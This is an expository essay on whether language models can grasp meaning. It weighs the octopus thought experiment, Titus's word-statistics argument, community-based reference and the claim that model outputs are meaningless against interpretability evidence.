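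In their thought experiment, two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. An octopus taps the cable. It is brilliant at finding statistical patterns but knows no English and cannot see the islands. After a long time it can predict B's replies, so it cuts the cable and answers A in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult, the octopus replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similar messages. But when a bear attacks and A grabs some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, the octopus cannot help, because it does not know what "bear" and "stick" refer to.

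Bender and Koller conclude that form contains too little information for anyone to learn its relation to things outside language, and that more form would not help. They also cite evidence that Dutch children who watch German television do not learn German from it, and that infants can learn to distinguish the sounds of Mandarin when a person in the room speaks them but not when they hear a recording. These findings are good evidence about how children learn but weaker evidence about language models, which have learned grammar from text in a way no child could.

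The octopus argument includes a prediction as well as a definition: Bender and Koller expected a system trained only on form to fail a sufficiently sensitive test. They tried some questions on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Its suggestions about the bear included punching it with a stick. When they asked it to continue "Three plus five equals", it gave seven, six, ten, five and, in one case, no number. They judged the sum to be beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?* (Titus, 2024), another sceptical paper, lists arithmetic among the things GPT-3 could do. GPT-3 came out in 2020 and also learned only by predicting text. Bender and Koller had reasoned that without meaning the octopus would have to memorise infinitely many replies, but this reasoning overlooks the possibility that it could generalise.

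Bender and Koller's definition is harder to test. They discuss models that learn to translate from separate collections of text in two languages, without any translations. They write that if these models became as accurate as ordinary translation systems, it would follow that accurate translation does not require understanding. This is consistent, but it means that success at translation could not count against their view. They could say the same about any other task, including the one in the bear example.

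### What text carries about the world

One reply is that what people write depends on what the world is like, so a system that predicts their words well may come to represent the world too, as the model that tracked the Othello board represented the board.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers a more direct comparison with the octopus. It reviews findings that the vectors from a model trained only on text can line up closely with those from a separate model trained only on images, after a simple transformation such as rotating and stretching one set. If *dog* is close to *wolf* and far from *car* in the text model, the vectors for pictures of these things are arranged in much the same way in the image model. On a flat map, three matched pairs of points that do not lie on a line are enough to fix such a transformation, which then gives the positions of all the other points.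 Real vectors have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so they need many more pairs.

If researchers have to supply those pairs, the text model has not connected its words to pictures by itself. But the result suggests that the octopus might be missing little. With enough labelled photographs to determine the transformation, it could perhaps pick out coconuts and bears in unlabelled ones.

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) objects that language models find patterns in how people describe the world, not patterns in the world. This is true of a model trained only on text. But a historian who studies old harvest records also learns from descriptions, and can still discover when there was a drought, because the weather affected what people wrote. Text does leave things out, including much that everyone takes for granted.

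Keller and Eisenmann discuss a standard test in which someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and, unable to see inside, believes it contains chocolate. When the psychologist Tomer Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 often still answered that the person would expect chocolate. Pi and colleagues traced many such errors to the model's failure to infer that people can see into a transparent bag, which a learner with eyes would hardly need to work out. When they added a sentence with that information to the story, many of the errors disappeared. The mistakes support the view that learning from text leaves gaps, but text can fill at least some of them.

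*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reports a mathematical result by Merrill and colleagues about learners that see assertions, such as a line of code stating that two expressions are equal. Such a learner can imitate the meanings of a language if the language is strongly transparent, which roughly requires each expression to have the same value wherever it occurs. Arithmetic meets this condition because 2 + 3 is always 5, but English does not, because the meanings of "I" and "here" change with the speaker. The result refutes the claim that form can never be enough to reproduce meaning, because it is enough for at least some artificial languages, but it does not guarantee the same for English.

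### Borrowing meaning from a community

Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a language model may refer to things in the same way that people refer to someone they have never met, because its training text consists of words with a history of use, not bare form. They imagine a student, Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that the mathematician Giuseppe Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, and repeats it. Kurt Gödel proved it, so Lucy's claim is false, but it is still about Peano, even though the only thing she believes about him is wrong. She can refer to him because she got the name from people who use it for him.

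This reply challenges the step from "no contact with bears" to "no reference to bears". It does not show that a model knows anything useful about bears, since Lucy knows nothing useful about Peano. It may also need a further condition, because Saul Kripke, the philosopher whose work inspired it, held that someone who picks up a name must intend to use it as others do. For example, a person who hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to a pet aardvark is not referring to the emperor when they call the pet by that name.

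Coelho Mollo and Millière propose conditions that do not mention intentions or a body. Rhee (2026) explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* that the conditions require a system's internal states to carry information about something in the world, and the system's history to have selected those states for carrying it. Evolution can do the selecting in animals, and training might do it in a model. Rhee adds that we cannot inspect the connection inside other people's heads, so we judge whether they refer to Paris by how they use the name, distinguish the city from Paris, Texas, and accept corrections. Rhee still claims only that models may have a derivative kind of reference, which depends on human practice and does not amount to human understanding.

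### Titus on word statistics

Titus makes the debate more testable by proposing that a system understands language only if the meanings of its internal states help to explain what it does. A state can carry information without meeting this condition, because it may be correlated with something that plays no part in the system's workings. Titus argues that language models probably fail the condition. People use words meaningfully, so the positions of words in text are correlated with their meanings, and a system that responds only to the positions will produce text that looks meaningful. This explanation is simpler than crediting the system with understanding, so Titus thinks we should prefer it until there is evidence against it.

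One of Titus's examples starts from a famous experiment in which people read about Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to think she is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found the same preference in systems that represent words as vectors based on the words around them. Invented two-number vectors show how this can happen. Suppose the first number reflects how often an expression occurs near words about politics, and the second how often it occurs near words about money. Linda's description has the vector (1, 0.2). Similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 when they point the same way.

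| Expression | Vector | Similarity to Linda's description |
|---|---|---|
| feminist | (1, 0) | 0.98 |
| feminist bank teller (the average of the other two) | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.83 |
| bank teller | (0, 1) | 0.20 |

The system ranks "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller", as people do, although nothing in it represents what a feminist is. Titus is right that this behaviour is poor evidence of understanding.

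The general argument is less secure, because a simpler explanation is better only if it explains as much. Titus accepts that training for prediction could in principle produce sensitivity to meaning. To show that it had, Titus says, researchers would have to alter a state inside the network and find that an explanation based on meanings predicts the effect better than one based on word statistics. In 2023 Titus knew of no such study of GPT-3 or ChatGPT.

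Some later experiments on language models come close to this standard. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced Texas with California inside Claude 3.5 Haiku, its answer changed to "Sacramento". This result fits both accounts, since "California" and "Sacramento" often occur together. The Othello experiment distinguishes the two accounts better, because the model's moves followed the altered board even when no game in its training data could have led to that board. This shows that predicting text can produce a state whose content explains what a system does, though an Othello board is much easier to represent than a hamburger or a bear.

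### Outputs without intentions

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, defend the most sweeping conclusion:

1. Words have a literal meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produces them has certain intentions.
2. Language models cannot have these intentions.
3. Therefore their outputs have no literal meaning.

To support the first premise, they imagine a woman called Sita who sees a baseball bat stuck in a window, mistakes it for an animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is. Most people would judge that Sita has said something false, so her intention seems to settle what "bat" meant, even though the other meaning would have made her sentence true. If an ant's trail in the sand happened to spell the same sentence, there would be no fact about which kind of bat it meant.

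The example is persuasive for ambiguous words. Mandelkern and Linzen would say that belonging to a linguistic community is usually enough, and that any intention needed is very slight. Hattiangadi and Schoubye agree that it can be slight. On their account, Sita has the intention if her thought that there is an animal in the window explains her words, even if she doesn't think about the intention itself.

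The second premise therefore depends partly on what happens inside a model, and here their case is weaker. They write that a model encodes "bat" in the same vector whether it refers to an animal or to sports equipment. That is true only of the vector the network starts with, which its layers then revise to fit the context. They also argue that a network has no information about whether its vectors represent English, proteins or the brain activity of a fish. But a single nerve cell also has no information about whether the pulses it receives began in the eye or the ear, and people can still mean things by what they say.

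Their remaining argument is that training gives a model beliefs only about which tokens go together, and no aim beyond predicting them. This argument infers what a model has learned from what its developers trained it to do. Claude 3.5 Haiku prepared the rhyme "rabbit" before it wrote the line, which shows that a model can have an internal state that guides several words towards a goal. Preparing a word is still very different from wanting to tell someone something, so the premise may be true, but researchers would have to establish it by examining models.

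Hattiangadi and Schoubye also consider Lederman and Mahowald's comparison of language models with photocopiers. A photocopy of a book means what the book means, although the copier has no intentions. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that a copier preserves its input, whereas a language model produces new text. They add that if people had written the same texts in a language with quite different meanings, the model would have learned the same parameters. That is correct, but such a language would be hard to find. If "dog" meant cat and "cat" meant dog, with every other word unchanged, people would write "cats bark" instead of "dogs bark", and the texts would be different. To keep the texts the same, one would have to change the meanings of many words together, in a way that preserved all the relations among them.

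Hattiangadi and Schoubye do not deny that people learn from language models. When a model answers that a bat is a mammal that can fly, readers treat the sentence as if a competent speaker had written it, and so give it what the two call "ersatz meaning". Readers may gain knowledge this way. Calling an output meaningless in this sense therefore does not imply that it is wrong, unhelpful or unintelligently produced.

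### Which versions can fail a test

Several of these replies rely on the fact that language models no longer learn only from text. Many now take in images, and developers train them on whether their code runs and let them use tools. The octopus argument doesn't apply to such models, as Bender and Koller allow, but that doesn't refute it. They described a model that sees all the Java programs on a public website but never what the programs do, and granted that tests with known inputs and outputs would supply some of the missing connection between the two. Developers give a model that kind of information when they reward it for writing programs that work.

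Titus, however, thinks that adding images only adds another set of correlations, between pictures and captions. A dollar bill has square corners, but they do not look square in a photograph taken at an angle, so a system may learn what pictures captioned "dollar bill" look like without representing the bill itself. Researchers can again intervene on a given system to investigate whether it represents the bill.

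| Argument | What the system is supposed to lack | Failures to expect | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Chinese room | Any grasp of what its symbols mean | None | No behaviour, only a reason to think that something besides the man could understand |
| The octopus | A link between words and what people use them to convey | Poor answers to new practical problems | Good answers from a model trained on text alone, unless one then decides that the problems never required meaning |
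| Titus | Internal states that work by virtue of their meaning | Mistakes where word statistics and meaning diverge | Interventions whose effects an account in terms of meaning predicts better |
| Meaningless outputs | The intention to communicate something | None | Internal states that do the work of such intentions |

The octopus thought experiment and Titus's argument give testers something to look for. The Chinese room and the argument about intentions mainly concern what should count as understanding or meaning. These two arguments can still be correct, just as a claim about what makes a promise binding can be, but a model's test scores are not evidence for or against them.

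None of the four shows by itself that a system cannot solve problems intelligently. Suppose the octopus told A to sharpen the longer stick, brace its end against a rock and point it at the bear, and that this worked. The octopus might still have no communicative intent and be unable to pick out a stick in a photograph, but its answer would be evidence of intelligence under the definitions that equate intelligence with achieving goals or handling new cases. Someone who uses "intelligence" in Block's sense, to mean having thought or reason, could object that thought must be *about* something and that the octopus's symbols are about nothing. But that premise needs its own defence, and Mandelkern and Linzen challenge it directly.

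The gap between the two ideas is especially clear in mathematics. Nobody has seen or touched a shape with a hundred dimensions, so being unable to see did not disadvantage a system that refuted the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. The proof-checker that confirmed the result works on form alone. A philosopher who concludes that the system did not understand its proof, in Searle's sense or in Hattiangadi and Schoubye's, still has to explain how the system found it.
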